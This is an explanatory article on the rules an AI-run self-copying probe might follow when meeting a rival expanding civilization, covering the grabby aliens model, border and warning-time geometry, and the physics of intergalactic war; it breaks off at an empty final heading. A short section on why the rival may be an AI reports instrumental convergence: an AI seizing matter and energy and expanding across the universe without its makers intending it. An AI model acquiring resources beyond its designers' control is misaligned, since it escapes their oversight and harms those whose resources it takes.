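# Default policies for meeting another expanding civilization or its AI

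## What a default policy is and why expanding civilizations would need one

A default policy, in the study of contact between expanding civilizations, is the set of rules that an uncrewed spacecraft follows when it meets another civilization's machines and no newer instruction has reached it. For example, a self-copying craft might enter orbit around a star with instructions to mine an asteroid, build copies of itself and send them on. It might then find that half of the asteroids are already gone and that machines of an unfamiliar design are hauling metal towards the star. A few of those machines might have begun to change course towards the craft.

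The craft is a *probe*. It has no crew, an AI runs it, and it settles new systems by copying itself. Its *home* is the civilization or governing centre that launched it and wrote its instructions. The probe is at the *front*, the moving outer edge of the volume its civilization has settled. The machines already at work belong to a *rival*, either another expanding civilization or an AI that expands on a civilization's behalf or in its place. A young biosphere or a people that has never left its planet is not a rival in this sense.

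A probe one million light-years from home would wait two million years for a reply to its first report. During that time, the machines it had encountered would keep copying themselves, so the probe would have to act on instructions it already carried.

A probe carries a default policy, which in decision theory is a function that assigns an action to every observation the probe might make. The observations include which side arrived first, how many machines the rival has, and whether it has sent a signal or opened fire. The five basic actions are to hold position, retreat, signal, bargain or fight. For example, a policy might require the probe to stop building and signal if the rival came first and has not fired, and to withdraw to the last settled system if the rival fires. A probe with no rule for rivals goes on following its rule for asteroids and may start mining the rival's equipment,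 which the rival could hardly tell apart from an attack.

### The grabby aliens model

An expanding civilization needs a default policy only if there are rivals to meet. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimated how common such rivals are, and much later work extends or attacks their estimate. They call a civilization *grabby* if it expands steadily in every direction, visibly changes the volume it controls, and lasts unless another such civilization displaces it. In their model, all grabby civilizations expand at the same speed, and none arises inside a volume that another already holds.

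The model starts from the puzzle of why humanity seems to have arisen so early. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that the path to intelligent life runs through "hard steps", each of which would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. He thought there were only one or two; later estimates run higher. The chance that one such step has happened by time *T* grows in proportion to *T*, and the chance that *n* of them have happened grows as *T*ⁿ. With six steps, doubling the time available multiplies the chance by 64. Advanced life should therefore appear mostly late and on long-lived planets. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of it should arise after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no habitable planet lasts beyond 50 billion years. They propose that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, so any civilization that finds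 the sky still empty must have arisen before then.

Three numbers define the model, and the authors think they can estimate each to within roughly a factor of four.

The *hard-steps power* is the exponent *n*. When all the steps succeed in time, they tend to be evenly spaced, however difficult each one was, so each gap should last about the available period divided by *n* + 1. Earth's period is about 5.4 billion years. The 1.1 billion years that remain for complex life imply 3.9 steps, while the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear imply 12.5. The paper uses 6 as a middle value and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.

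They estimate the *birth rate* by treating the present date as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations arise. They argue that this works even if humanity never expands, just as someone on a strange planet who can tell how high they could jump has learned something about its gravity without jumping.

The *expansion speed* is estimated from the fact that we see nothing odd in the sky. If civilizations expanded slowly, light from their fronts would travel far ahead of them, and many young civilizations would see enormous altered volumes. When a front moves fast, its light stays only slightly ahead of it, so the front has already reached most places from which it could be seen. Speeds below about a third of lightspeed fit the empty sky poorly, and the paper concludes that grabby civilizations expand at more than half of lightspeed.

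On these inputs, grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume. Each will end up with between 10⁵ and 3×10⁷ galaxies, and humanity's descendants, if they expand, could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. The wait varies widely even with the inputs fixed, because it depends on where and when the neighbours arise. At half lightspeed and a power of 6, the middle half of the simulated waits runs from 0.49 to 2.2 billion years; at three quarters of lightspeed and a power of 12, it runs from 0.19 to 0.88 billion. Earlier models by the physicist S. Jay Olson are consistent with this picture. They put such domains on the order of a billion light-years from Earth, according to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology.

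### Objections and revisions

Most critics dispute the hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, point out that the early Earth was hostile to humans and to some of their necessary ancestors, such as the first cells with nuclei and the first animals. Each could appear only after the planet's surface had changed enough to support it. On this account, humans appeared when they did because those changes were slow, and none of the steps need have been a fluke. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have falsified the hard-steps model, only to have a testable alternative. If they are right, the *T*ⁿ law loses its basis, and so does much of the case that humans are early.

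The astronomer David Kipping raised two more objections in a video. He said that small red stars may not support complex life, which would remove the puzzle without any aliens, and that nobody can falsify a claim about fronts that arrive almost together with their own light. Hanson replied in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that ocean worlds escape most of the problems that planets of small stars face, and that once astronomers see an alien volume, they will confirm a high speed as easily as a low one. The second answer partly concedes Kipping's point, since until then the evidence for high speed is that nobody has seen such a volume. Hanson was more worried about Kipping's alternative. If intelligence is close to inevitable on planets like Earth, then an empty sky means that almost no intelligent species ever expands, which Hanson finds much harder to believe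 than rare life.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) presents a later model that does not assume hard steps. Its three inputs are the rate λ at which a galaxy spontaneously launches a self-spreading expansion, the speed of the front, and the earliest date at which launches can begin. The filled fraction of the universe is then *f* = 1 − e^(−*k*λ), where *k* depends on the speed, the start date and the expansion of space. With launches possible from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and fronts moving at a tenth of lightspeed, half of the universe would be full by now if one galaxy in a million had ever launched an expansion. Near lightspeed, one in a billion would be enough. Kipping calculates these thresholds but does not estimate the real rate, which could be zero. The calculation shows that even a very small fraction of galaxies launching expansions could crowd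 the universe with rivals, without assuming Carter's hard steps.

Kipping also asks which launch rate would produce the most observers in humanity's position. If civilizations arise in proportion to λ, and only in the unfilled part of space, their number is proportional to λe^(−*k*λ). This peaks at *k*λ = 1, where about 63% of the universe is full. That figure is not far from Hanson and colleagues' 40–50%, though it comes from a disputed heuristic that favours universes with many observers.

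The estimated chance of meeting a grabby civilization depends heavily on which rule of anthropic reasoning is used. Anthropic reasoning is the branch of probability that deals with evidence about one's own existence. Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, redoes the calculation under rival rules. The self-indication assumption has people reason as if they were randomly chosen from all possible observers, which favours worlds with many civilizations like ours. Under this assumption, grabby civilizations in humanity's future are almost certain. The self-sampling assumption has people reason as if they were randomly chosen from the observers who actually exist in some chosen class. When that class is civilizations that have not yet become grabby, Cook finds about an 85% chance that there is no grabby civilization humanity's descendants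 could ever meet. Hanson and colleagues reached the opposite result, though Cook thinks they implicitly used the same rule.

In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson traced the difference to Cook's starting assumptions. Cook's prior puts the longest habitable lifetime of any planet at around 10 billion years, although the median planet lasts about 5,000 billion. If planets were that short-lived, we would not be early. Hanson has a point, but Cook also tried a median of 500 billion years and still found a 58% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The disagreement remains open, but someone writing a probe's instructions may not need to settle it. Even Cook's sceptical rule leaves roughly a 15% chance of a rival, and carrying an instruction it never uses would place almost no burden on the probe.

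Two further doubts concern what a filled universe would look like. Kipping and Lewis, in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024), observe that a nearly full universe with an empty patch around Earth fits poorly with the cosmological principle, the working assumption that no region is special. Hanson and colleagues expect the universe to be only about half full so far, which softens the problem. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, disputes that expanders would be conspicuous at all. He imagines ten-kilogram probes at a hundredth of lightspeed, which could cross the Galaxy in about ten million years while doing little that a telescope would detect. His paper is a hypothesis with order-of-magnitude estimates, but Hanson and colleagues concede that if alien volumes look only subtly different, the empty sky no longer constrains how fast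 civilizations expand. A probe would also have no warning of a quiet rival until it arrived, as in the scene around the half-mined star.

### What the model leaves out

These estimates don't cover what happens when civilizations meet. Hanson and colleagues assume only that once a grabby civilization controls a place, some grabby civilization always will. Civilizations that meet "might fight over volumes, or maintain peaceful borders". Their diagrams show coloured regions that grow until they touch and then freeze, but they froze the borders "for concreteness only". That choice doesn't affect the estimated waiting time until a meeting, but it does affect the count of 10⁵ to 3×10⁷ galaxies per civilization, which assumes that every civilization stops expanding at first contact and keeps what it has.

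Other writers have filled the gap in different ways. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, assumes that whoever reaches a place first owns it and that nobody wishes to share or fight, which is enough to fix a border. He leaves the game theory to later work. Hanson, in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, another Overcoming Bias post, expects grabby civilizations to come into direct conflict at their borders but doesn't model it. Cook models a toy war in which everyone fights for everything, each side's chance of winning is proportional to its volume, and the losers keep nothing. He also models a toy economy in which civilizations trade. These writers chose their assumptions for convenience, so a default policy can't be based on them.

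### Why the rival may be an AI

Olson gives a reason to doubt that anyone is directing the machines around that star. More matter and energy help with almost any goal, so a sufficiently powerful AI will tend to acquire them unless its designers take explicit care to prevent this. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. A species could therefore set off an expansion through the universe without wanting one. Advanced aliens may typically be "monks who have forsaken all worldly gain", Olson writes, and their accidents with badly designed AI could still be among the largest observable phenomena in existence. He calls such an expanding AI a "civilization" only out of habit.

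The premise comes from theory, and not everyone draws the same conclusion from it. Ivliev describes a 2026 article in which Sergey Popov argues that much of the urge to expand is about prestige and romance, and that a rational AI with a say in the decision would talk its makers out of it. Ivliev answers that once machines can mine, build and repair on their own, expansion takes little effort and protects against disaster, so at least some civilizations would choose it. Olson's argument holds even if Popov is right about most civilizations, because a probe would meet rivals only from those that do expand, including any whose expansion nobody intended.

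A default policy changes in two ways if the rival is an AI rather than a society. The AI may have no home civilization that a probe could appeal to, because its makers are dead or never controlled it. It may also be easier to predict. Olson suggests that a single superintelligence with a simple goal might behave uniformly enough for game theory to describe it well. The probe's own side is in a similar position, since Cook expects humanity to hand its future to an AI whose values, decision-making and promises may be locked in from the start.

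### Payoffs, disagreement and commitment

In a simple example, two civilizations reach the same cluster of 100 unclaimed star systems at the same moment. Each cares only about how many systems it ends up with, so that number is its *payoff*, the game theory term for how much an outcome is worth by that side's own goals. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the war ruins 40 systems. The winner keeps the other 60 and the loser gets nothing, so each side's expected payoff is 30.

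If talks fail here, the two sides fight and each gets 30, so 30 for each side is the *disagreement point*. Any division that gives both sides more than 30 is better for both than fighting. This includes 50–50, 35–65 and 65–35, and bargaining theory is largely about how to choose among such divisions.

Now suppose one home builds its probes so that they cannot accept fewer than 65 systems and will fight if refused. This is a *commitment*, which binds the side's later conduct and cannot be undone even when keeping it harms the side. A rival that learns of the commitment in time and believes it does better to accept the remaining 35 systems than to fight for an expected 30. But the rival's home may have built its probes the same way. Then the two sides demand 130 systems out of 100, and their probes go to war because neither can back down, even though each side expects only 30 systems from fighting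 and could have had 50.

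## Where and when two expanding fronts meet

In the example of the 100 unclaimed systems, both civilizations arrived at the same moment. Two real fronts would arrive simultaneously only along one surface in space. Its position depends on when each civilization set out and how fast it travels, and can be found with Olson's 2017 model.

### The first-arrival line

Olson assumes that both civilizations expand in every direction at the same constant speed *v*, because he expects advanced technology to run into the same practical limits everywhere. Whichever civilization reaches a place first owns everything in it. The border is thin, and two neighbours would rarely share a galaxy, because probes that reach an empty galaxy fill it much faster than a rival could cross from the next one. Olson (2015), in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, estimates that probes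 stop at each galaxy for something like 1,000 or 10,000 years and take millions of years to fly between galaxies.

The expansion of the universe complicates the calculation because distances grow while the probes travel. Olson uses *co-moving* distances, measured on a grid that stretches with space, so galaxies keep roughly the same coordinates. Hanson and colleagues do the same and also replace ordinary time with *conformal time*, in which each year counts for less as the universe grows. With both changes, a front crosses the grid at a constant rate, and arithmetic for flat, unexpanding space still works.

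This holds only if the front keeps up its speed relative to the galaxies around it, and a coasting probe gradually loses that speed. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) reports a calculation by Stuart Armstrong in which a probe launched at half of lightspeed reaches about 4 billion light-years if it never refuels and about 7.5 billion if it stops every billion years to regain its speed. A front made of self-copying probes stops far more often than that.

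To find the border, take any point in space and let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be its distances from the two homes. The fronts need times *r*₁/*v* and *r*₂/*v* to get there. If both civilizations start together, they arrive together wherever *r*₁ = *r*₂. These points form a flat plane halfway between the homes, at right angles to the line that joins them. This plane is the *first-arrival line*, the border that results if each place belongs to whichever civilization reaches it first. (It is a line on a flat map and a surface in space.)

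If one civilization has a head start of *h* years, it has already covered a distance *vh* when the other sets out, so the two fronts meet wherever *r*₁ − *r*₂ = *vh*. Because this difference in distance is constant, the meeting points lie on a hyperboloid, a bowl-shaped surface that curves around the later civilization's home. A longer head start moves the bowl closer to that home and makes it narrower. If *vh* is larger than the distance between the two homes, the earlier civilization reaches the later one's home before the later one has launched anything.

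Some pairs of civilizations never meet, because the accelerating expansion of the universe limits how far any front can get. A civilization that starts today can reach at most 16.7 billion light-years at lightspeed, and proportionally less at lower speeds. Two civilizations that launch now at a tenth of lightspeed would each stop at about 1.7 billion light-years, so they would never meet if their homes were more than about 3.3 billion light-years apart.

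### When the later civilization can see the earlier one

Olson's main case is a young civilization that is about to launch its first probes when it sees a rival, 3 billion light-years away, doing the same. That light left 3 billion years ago, and the rival has been expanding ever since. At 0.9c, or nine tenths of lightspeed, its front has covered 2.7 billion light-years, so its nearest probes are 0.3 billion light-years away. If the young civilization launches at once, the two fronts meet halfway across that gap, and the border lies 0.15 billion light-years from its own home and 2.85 billion from the rival's.

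On the far side, the later civilization can still travel up to 15 billion light-years. But the sides of the bowl soon straighten into a cone that points away from the rival, and at 0.9c the cone's edge is only 26° from its centre line. It covers about 5% of the sky. Olson's formula for the final volumes gives the following results for the same pair of homes at other speeds:

| Speed of both civilizations | Border's distance from the later home (million light-years) | Later civilization's volume, as a share of what it would have had alone | Later civilization's volume (cubes a billion light-years on a side) |
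|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 750 | 35% | 860 |
| 0.75c | 375 | 16% | 1,350 |
| 0.9c | 150 | 6% | 910 |
| 0.99c | 15 | 0.6% | 120 |

In the model, both civilizations expand at the same speed, which is limited by physics and engineering and which neither side chooses. The later civilization's final volume is largest when that speed is about 0.75c. Below 0.75c, a higher speed helps the later civilization because it gets further before cosmic expansion stops it. Above 0.75c, a higher speed helps the earlier civilization so much more that the later one ends up with less space. The earlier civilization gets about four times as much space as the later one at 0.5c and about 25 times as much at 0.9c.

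A distant rival leaves the later civilization not much more room than a near one. Olson compares a rival just outside our supercluster with one 8 billion light-years away, about the furthest he considers plausible, and finds that the later civilization's final volume differs by less than a factor of two over a wide range of speeds. The difference is small because a more distant rival has had more time to expand while its light was on the way. Olson calls these best cases because he assumes that the later civilization sees the rival just as it starts expanding and that no other rivals are still out of sight.

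With two visible rivals, the young civilization may end up *trapped*, Olson's word for running into a border in every direction. Each rival blocks the side facing it, and the faster everyone travels, the further each border wraps around the young civilization. If both rivals are 3 billion light-years away and 90° apart in the sky, the borders surround it at speeds above 0.758c. If the rivals are on opposite sides of the sky, this happens at speeds above 0.29c. At lower speeds, cosmic expansion halts all three fronts before they close the gap.

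### Smooth spheres and real galaxies

Matter in the universe clumps into filaments and clusters separated by large voids, and probes can stop only where there is something to mine. To see whether a front would still be round, Olson took galaxy positions from the Millennium Run, a large computer simulation of cosmic structure. He placed a home galaxy in one corner and let probes travel from galaxy to galaxy in hops of up to 60 million light-years. The first hop reached 148 galaxies. He calculated the shortest route to each of the 44,215 galaxies within 500 million light-years. On average, the route was only 1.1% longer than a straight line, with a standard deviation of 0.85 percentage points.

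So a front that hops between galaxies is very nearly a sphere, at least with hops of that length. A 1.1% detour over 500 million light-years adds 5.5 million light-years, less than the average galaxy spacing of about 8 million. The border would be slightly ragged, and the exact routes would determine which side got some of the galaxies along it.

This check assumes, without testing it, that the first to arrive owns the place, which is harder to defend if settling a galaxy is slow. Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, distinguishes the time when the first probes pass from the time when a civilization is using all the usable matter. His default delay between the two is 100 million years, so a front moving at half the speed of light would run 50 million light-years ahead of the fully developed territory behind it. In a wide band along the border,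 each side's probes could reach galaxies that the other side had already reached but mostly not yet used.

In the 2014 model, a place also counts as taken only once it is fully developed, so the space a civilization gets depends on its development time as well as its speed. In one run, Olson compares civilizations that move at 0.5c and need 10 million years to develop a place with others that move at 0.52c and need 100 million. Among civilizations that start early, the faster type ends up with more space on average. Among those that start late, when the universe is crowded, the type that develops its territory sooner does better. Two civilizations could therefore agree that the first comer owns a galaxy but disagree about whether that means the first to arrive or the first to finish developing it.

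### How much warning a probe gets

A default policy can use any advance notice of a rival's expansion. For an observer who stays at home, the notice lasts from when the rival's first light arrives until its front arrives. *Once we can see them, it's too late*, a post on Scott Aaronson's blog, calls this a "tiny cosmic window". With a rival one billion light-years away, the window lasts a billion years if the front moves at 0.5c, 250 million at 0.8c and 10 million at 0.99c.

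A probe at the front gets less, because it is flying towards the rival. The calculation here is not Olson's, but it needs only simple arithmetic. Assume flat, static space and two homes a distance *d* apart. Both launch at the same moment and expand at the same speed *v* = β*c*, where β is the fraction of lightspeed. On the line between the homes, the fronts meet halfway, after a time *d*/(2β*c*). Light from the rival's launch comes towards the probe at *c* while the probe moves towards the light at β*c*, so they meet after *d*/((1 + β)*c*). The warning is the difference between these two times:

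(*d*/*c*) × (1 − β) / (2β(1 + β))

For homes one billion light-years apart, the warning time is 333 million years at 0.5c, 69 million at 0.8c and 2.5 million at 0.99c. Probes that travel at an angle to the line between the homes meet the rival later and get more warning. Ordinary clocks would show slightly longer times, because the universe will grow by about 7% over the next billion years.

The probe gets a long warning by human standards, but what it sees is badly out of date. At an expansion speed of 0.8c, it first sees the rival civilization launching its first probes from 556 million light-years away. By the time that light arrives, the rival's front is only 111 million light-years away and approaching.

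The warning is also too short for home to help. The light that reaches the probe reaches home after *d*/*c*, and a report from the probe would travel no faster. If the fronts move at more than half of lightspeed, they meet before home first sees the rival. An order sent from home at that moment takes another *d*/(2*c*) to reach the meeting point, so it arrives in time only if the fronts move at less than a third of lightspeed. At 0.8*c*, with homes a billion light-years apart, the order arrives 875 million years after the meeting.

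Further out, home may never learn of a meeting. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson 2022) calculates how many messages a colony and its home can exchange before cosmic expansion cuts them off. For a front that starts today and moves at speed β (as a fraction of *c*), a colony at distance *R* can exchange about *R*max/*R* − 1/β one-way messages with home, where *R*max is 16.6 billion light-years. If the front moves at 0.5c, a colony 500 million light-years away can exchange about 31 messages in total. At that speed, colonies in only 30% of the volume the civilization finally settles can send home even one message, and colonies in only an eighth of it can send a message and receive a reply. If the front moves faster than about 0.26c, colonies in most of the final volume can never report home.

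### Why so many meetings are first contacts

The fronts first touch at the midpoint between the homes, and the meetings then spread outward along the border. Near the midpoint, they spread faster than light can carry news of the first meeting, so later probes can't learn from what happened there. If the homes are one billion light-years apart and the fronts expand at 0.5c, a place on the border 100 million light-years from the midpoint is only about 10 million light-years further from each home than the midpoint is. The fronts therefore meet there about 20 million years after the first meeting, while a signal from the midpoint takes 100 million years to arrive.

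The general result takes a few more steps, under the same assumptions as the warning time. A place on the border at distance ρ from the midpoint lies √((*d*/2)² + ρ²) from each home. The fronts reach it after that distance divided by β*c*. It follows that the ring of new meetings spreads along the border at a speed of

β*c* × √((*d*/2)² + ρ²) / ρ

Close to the midpoint this speed has no upper limit, and far away it falls towards β*c*. No physical law is broken, because nothing travels along the ring. The probes at each place have come from their own homes. The ring slows to lightspeed at a radius of

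(*d*/2) × β / √(1 − β²)

which is 0.29*d* at 0.5c and 0.67*d* at 0.8c. Inside that radius, no probe can have news of any other meeting when its own begins, so every meeting there is a first contact.

Hanson and colleagues estimate that there are about 70 million galaxies per cubic gigaparsec, which gives an average spacing of 8 million light-years. If the two homes are a billion light-years apart, a rough count is that the disc of first contacts crosses about 4,000 galaxies at 0.5c and about 22,000 at 0.8c. Meetings inside the disc go on for 155 million years at 0.5c and 417 million years at 0.8c.

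If the probes in one of these galaxies agree on a border while those in the next open fire, neither group can find out about the other in time to change what it does. Civilizations can make their probes behave consistently across the disc only by giving them the same policy before they leave, or by sending it early enough to catch up with them. The probes may know that the rival exists, since light from its launch has reached them, but they can't know how it behaves when it meets another civilization.

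Beyond the disc, news of earlier meetings reaches probes before the rival does. Just outside it, that news comes only from nearby meetings. News of the first meeting arrives before the rival only at distances from the midpoint greater than *d*β/(1 − β²), which is 0.67*d* at 0.5c and 2.2*d* at 0.8c. Probes that far out could follow a policy that depends on how earlier meetings went.

### Unequal speeds and hidden rivals

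If one civilization is faster, the border shifts towards the slower one and bends around it. Given enough time, the faster front can surround the slower civilization's territory, even if both started together. The time gained by travelling faster grows with distance, so it can outweigh a head start. Sandberg calculates that a later probe still arrives first if *L*(1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂) is greater than its delay, where *L* is the distance, *v*₁ the lower speed and *v*₂ the higher. Near lightspeed, a speed difference of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay over a billion light-years. Olson's *Capturing the cosmos* gives an example at lower speeds, in which a probe launched from Earth at 51% of lightspeed reaches the nearest large galaxy 100,000 years before one launched at the same time at 50%.

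The faster side also gets more warning, because it reaches the rival's light sooner. If the two homes are a billion light-years apart and the fronts move at 0.8c and 0.5c, a probe on the faster front first sees the rival 214 million years before meeting it, while a probe on the slower front sees its rival 103 million years before.

A probe's designers should probably expect fast rivals. In Olson's 2014 model, the share of space that a type of civilization fills depends on the product of how often it arises and the cube of its expansion speed. Civilizations that expand at a tenth of the speed would have to arise a thousand times as often to fill as much space.

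Hiding doesn't move the first-arrival line, but it removes the warning. Olson's 2014 model includes a mild form of hiding, because he assumes that distant observers can't see the thin front of probes, only the large-scale engineering behind it. If signs of that engineering appear 100 million years after the probes pass, starting at the rival's home, the warning in the equal-speed example falls from 333 to 267 million years at 0.5c and from 69 to 14 million at 0.8c. At 0.99c there is no warning. If only one civilization hides, it still gets its own full warning, so it could prepare for a meeting that the other doesn't know is coming.

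Olson also ran a more extreme case, with probes traveling at 0.94c and a delay of 800 million years. In that run, civilizations would have filled 98.8% of the universe by now, and an observer in 97.5% of the remaining empty space would see no sign of them.

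## What war between expanding civilizations would cost

Two civilizations that meet at the first-arrival line may each want what lies on the other's side. Whether they have reason to fight depends largely on whether attacking takes more resources than defending. AI researcher Beren Millidge worked through the physics in a November 2025 essay, "Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant", and Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, presented the argument in a 2026 video. They argue that war between galaxies is *defence-dominant*, meaning that an attack takes far more resources than resisting it, as long as the defender has prepared.

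One example is a war between two civilizations whose galaxies are 2.5 million light-years apart, the distance from the Milky Way to Andromeda. Each civilization fills its galaxy, uses the energy of all its stars and has already invented everything that physics allows. Nothing travels faster than light. The attacker can use lasers, fast projectiles or an invasion fleet. The example favours the attacker because most large galaxies are further than this from their neighbours.

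### Lasers

The attacker would surround its stars with swarms of solar collectors, known as Dyson spheres, and turn the power into laser light. Wiblin gives the combined beam a power of 10³⁵ watts, the output of about 260 million suns. Blowing the Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2×10³² joules, so the beam would deliver enough energy in two milliseconds, not the few microseconds given in the video. The defender would get no warning, because no signal can travel faster than the beam.

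The beam also has to arrive narrow, and diffraction makes every beam spread. At a distance *L*, light of wavelength λ from a mirror of diameter *D* makes a spot with a radius of about

1.22 × λ*L* / *D*

Focusing light with a wavelength of one micrometre onto a spot 300 km in radius from 2.5 million light-years away takes a mirror about 10¹¹ metres across, or two thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Millidge expected mirrors thousands of kilometres across to be enough, but a 5,000-km mirror would make a spot 5.8 million km in radius. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of his essay, treats this underestimate as his biggest mistake, but its own figure for the mirror's width is at least a thousand times larger than needed.

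The mistake barely affects the argument. A Dyson sphere as far from its star as the Earth is from the Sun has about 40 times the area of a solid mirror 10¹¹ metres across. The mirror would have to be nearly solid, because a sparse array of small lasers sends most of its light outside the central spot. Destroying a planet doesn't require such a narrow beam anyway. At 10³⁵ watts, even the 5.8-million-km spot would deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart in about half an hour. A pseudonymous blog post, *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026), rules out lasers between galaxies, but mainly because it considers a mirror one kilometre wide, whose beam would spread over light-years. Its figure for the spot size from a planet-sized mirror is a thousand times too large because of a unit conversion error.

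The laser is limited because the attacker sees each target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably over those 5 million years, but a habitat with an engine can change course. If it changes its velocity by one metre per second, a slow walking pace, it could end up 160 billion km from where the attacker expects it, more than 1,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Millidge's first defence is therefore to stop living around stars. The defender extracts the stars' hydrogen and shares it among billions of fusion-powered habitats that change course at random.

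An attacker could widen the beam to cover more space. By a rough calculation, a beam of 10³⁵ watts can melt a metre of steel in about a quarter of an hour across a spot 380 times as wide as the Earth's orbit. That spot covers a whole planetary system, so habitats that only change their orbits around a star are still in danger. But sweeping a disc 100,000 light-years across at that rate would take about two billion years.

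*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* objects that scattered habitats give off as much waste heat as concentrated ones. They do, but the heat only shows the attacker where the habitats were millions of years ago. The critique's second objection, to Millidge's suggestion that a defender could also shelter behind a black hole, is stronger. A black hole's gravity bends light around it and focuses it on the far side.

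Dispersal also has drawbacks. Millidge accepts that mobile habitats use energy less efficiently than Dyson spheres, and that widely spaced computers work together more slowly than closely packed ones. Despite these drawbacks, the defender must disperse in peacetime, because the beam may be the first sign of hostility.

### Projectiles near lightspeed

The attacker could instead launch solid projectiles, called relativistic kill vehicles. According to *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection*, each kilogram carries 1.2×10¹⁷ joules at 0.9c, equal to 28 megatons of TNT, and more than four times as much at 0.99c. A million-tonne projectile at 0.9c would carry about as much energy as the Sun emits in a third of a second, so a civilization that controls a whole galaxy could launch vast numbers of them. Unlike a laser beam, a projectile can carry sensors and engines. It can survey the defender's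 galaxy during the last tens of thousands of years of its flight, choose a habitat and steer towards it until impact.

The defender gets a warning because light from the launch arrives first. If the projectile travels at β*c* over a distance *L*, the warning lasts

(*L*/*c*) × (1/β − 1)

A defender that sees a launch 2.5 million light-years away has about 280,000 years before the projectile arrives at 0.9c, slightly more than the 250,000 that Wiblin gives, and 25,000 years at 0.99c. If it misses the launch and first detects the projectile 1,000 light-years away, it has 111 years at 0.9c and 10 years at 0.99c.

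The defender can make the projectile miss without stopping it, by using a laser to burn off part of its surface. This blinds the sensors and pushes the projectile sideways, and it misses if the push is larger than its remaining fuel can correct. According to the critique, this takes a lot of energy, since pushing a million-tonne projectile sideways by 25 metres per second would take about 10²⁰ joules. But that is only about a millionth of the energy the projectile carries at 0.9c.

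The critique also overestimates the defender's time by assuming that a projectile one light-hour away leaves 4,000 seconds to push it 100 km off course. Light from that point takes an hour to reach the target, and by then the projectile is 400 seconds from impact. When a laser pulse from the target reaches it, about 210 seconds remain. The defender would have to push 19 times as hard, which by the critique's estimate still takes less than one part in 50,000 of the projectile's energy. Defensive stations further out would have more time.

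These energy ratios apply only to projectiles that the defender detects in time. The attacker can keep projectiles cold and dark, surround them with decoys, and have each one split near its target into thousands of pieces. Even a one-gram piece moving at 0.99c carries energy equivalent to 131 kilotons of TNT. The defender can place sensors far outside its galaxy and scatter dust along the likely approaches, so that incoming projectiles light up when they hit the grains. Millidge thinks the defender would probably win this contest but isn't certain. This is the least secure part of his argument, because no one can calculate how well a mature civilization could hide or detect a projectile.

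### Invasion fleets and self-copying probes

An invasion fleet has to slow down when it arrives. Wiblin says that the equipment for braking weighs about as much as the equipment for speeding up, but a rocket would do far worse because it must carry its braking fuel at full speed. A rocket whose exhaust leaves at a tenth of lightspeed needs 242 kg of fuel to stop each kilogram of ship from 0.5c, and about 2.5 million kg to stop it from 0.9c. As the critique notes, a ship could brake without fuel with a magnetic sail, which drags against the thin gas between the stars. Either method gives off radiation that the defender could watch for thousands of years. The fleet then arrives with no industry, millions of light-years from help, in a galaxy full of enemy factories and lasers.

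*The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* argues that a few self-copying probes would be the most dangerous weapon, because they build their arsenal from the defender's asteroids. If each probe makes ten copies every 5,000 years, a million probes become 10¹⁷ in 55,000 years. The defender would have to find every probe, since one survivor could start copying again. The probes' main weakness is copying errors. If one copy in a thousand contains an error, only 37% of probes are still exact copies after 1,000 generations, and a mutant that only copies itself may crowd out those that also fight.

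The claim that one missed probe is enough seems too strong for a mature galaxy. A probe needs thousands of years to multiply, gives off heat as it works, and has to take its material from places that somebody already uses or watches. The claim is more plausible where much of the galaxy is still empty.

Wiblin concludes on economic grounds that an attacker would almost certainly use more resources in the war than it could gain. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would end up with more of them by staying home and converting its own galaxy. The critique agrees with the conclusion but calls the argument circular, because Millidge assumes two equal sides. That charge isn't quite right, because one of two equal sides can still gain by striking first, as when two countries have exposed nuclear missiles. The argument depends much more on the assumption that the defender is already mature and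 dispersed, which is usually false at a front.

### How the balance changes with distance

In the podcast interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg argued that war is likely at some scales and unlikely at others. Everything in Earth orbit is close together and moves fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are a serious danger. An enemy on Mars has months to move out of a missile's way. Better engines may later make neighbouring stars easy to reach, which would bring some of the danger back. Several hostile parties would also find it hard to share one planetary system. War becomes slow again across a galaxy. On the largest scales, cosmic expansion separates the parts of a civilization so completely that one part can't tell the others it has declared war.

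The formulas above show how large the differences are:

| | Same planetary system (1 light-hour) | Neighbouring stars (10 light-years) | Neighbouring galaxies (2.5 million light-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the attacker's information when a laser hits | 2 hours | 20 years | 5 million years |
| How far a target can stray in that time after a change of 1 metre per second | 7 km | 630,000 km | 160 billion km |
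| Mirror needed for a spot 300 km in radius | 4.4 metres | 385 km | 96 million km |
| Warning of a projectile at 0.9c | 7 minutes | 13 months | 280,000 years |

Random movement protects a habitat almost completely from a beam fired across intergalactic distances. It gives little protection within a planetary system, where the beam's 300-km spot easily covers a target that has strayed by seven kilometres. Between neighbouring stars, protection depends on how much the target can move, so a ship could stray well outside the beam but an asteroid mine couldn't.

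### War at a new border

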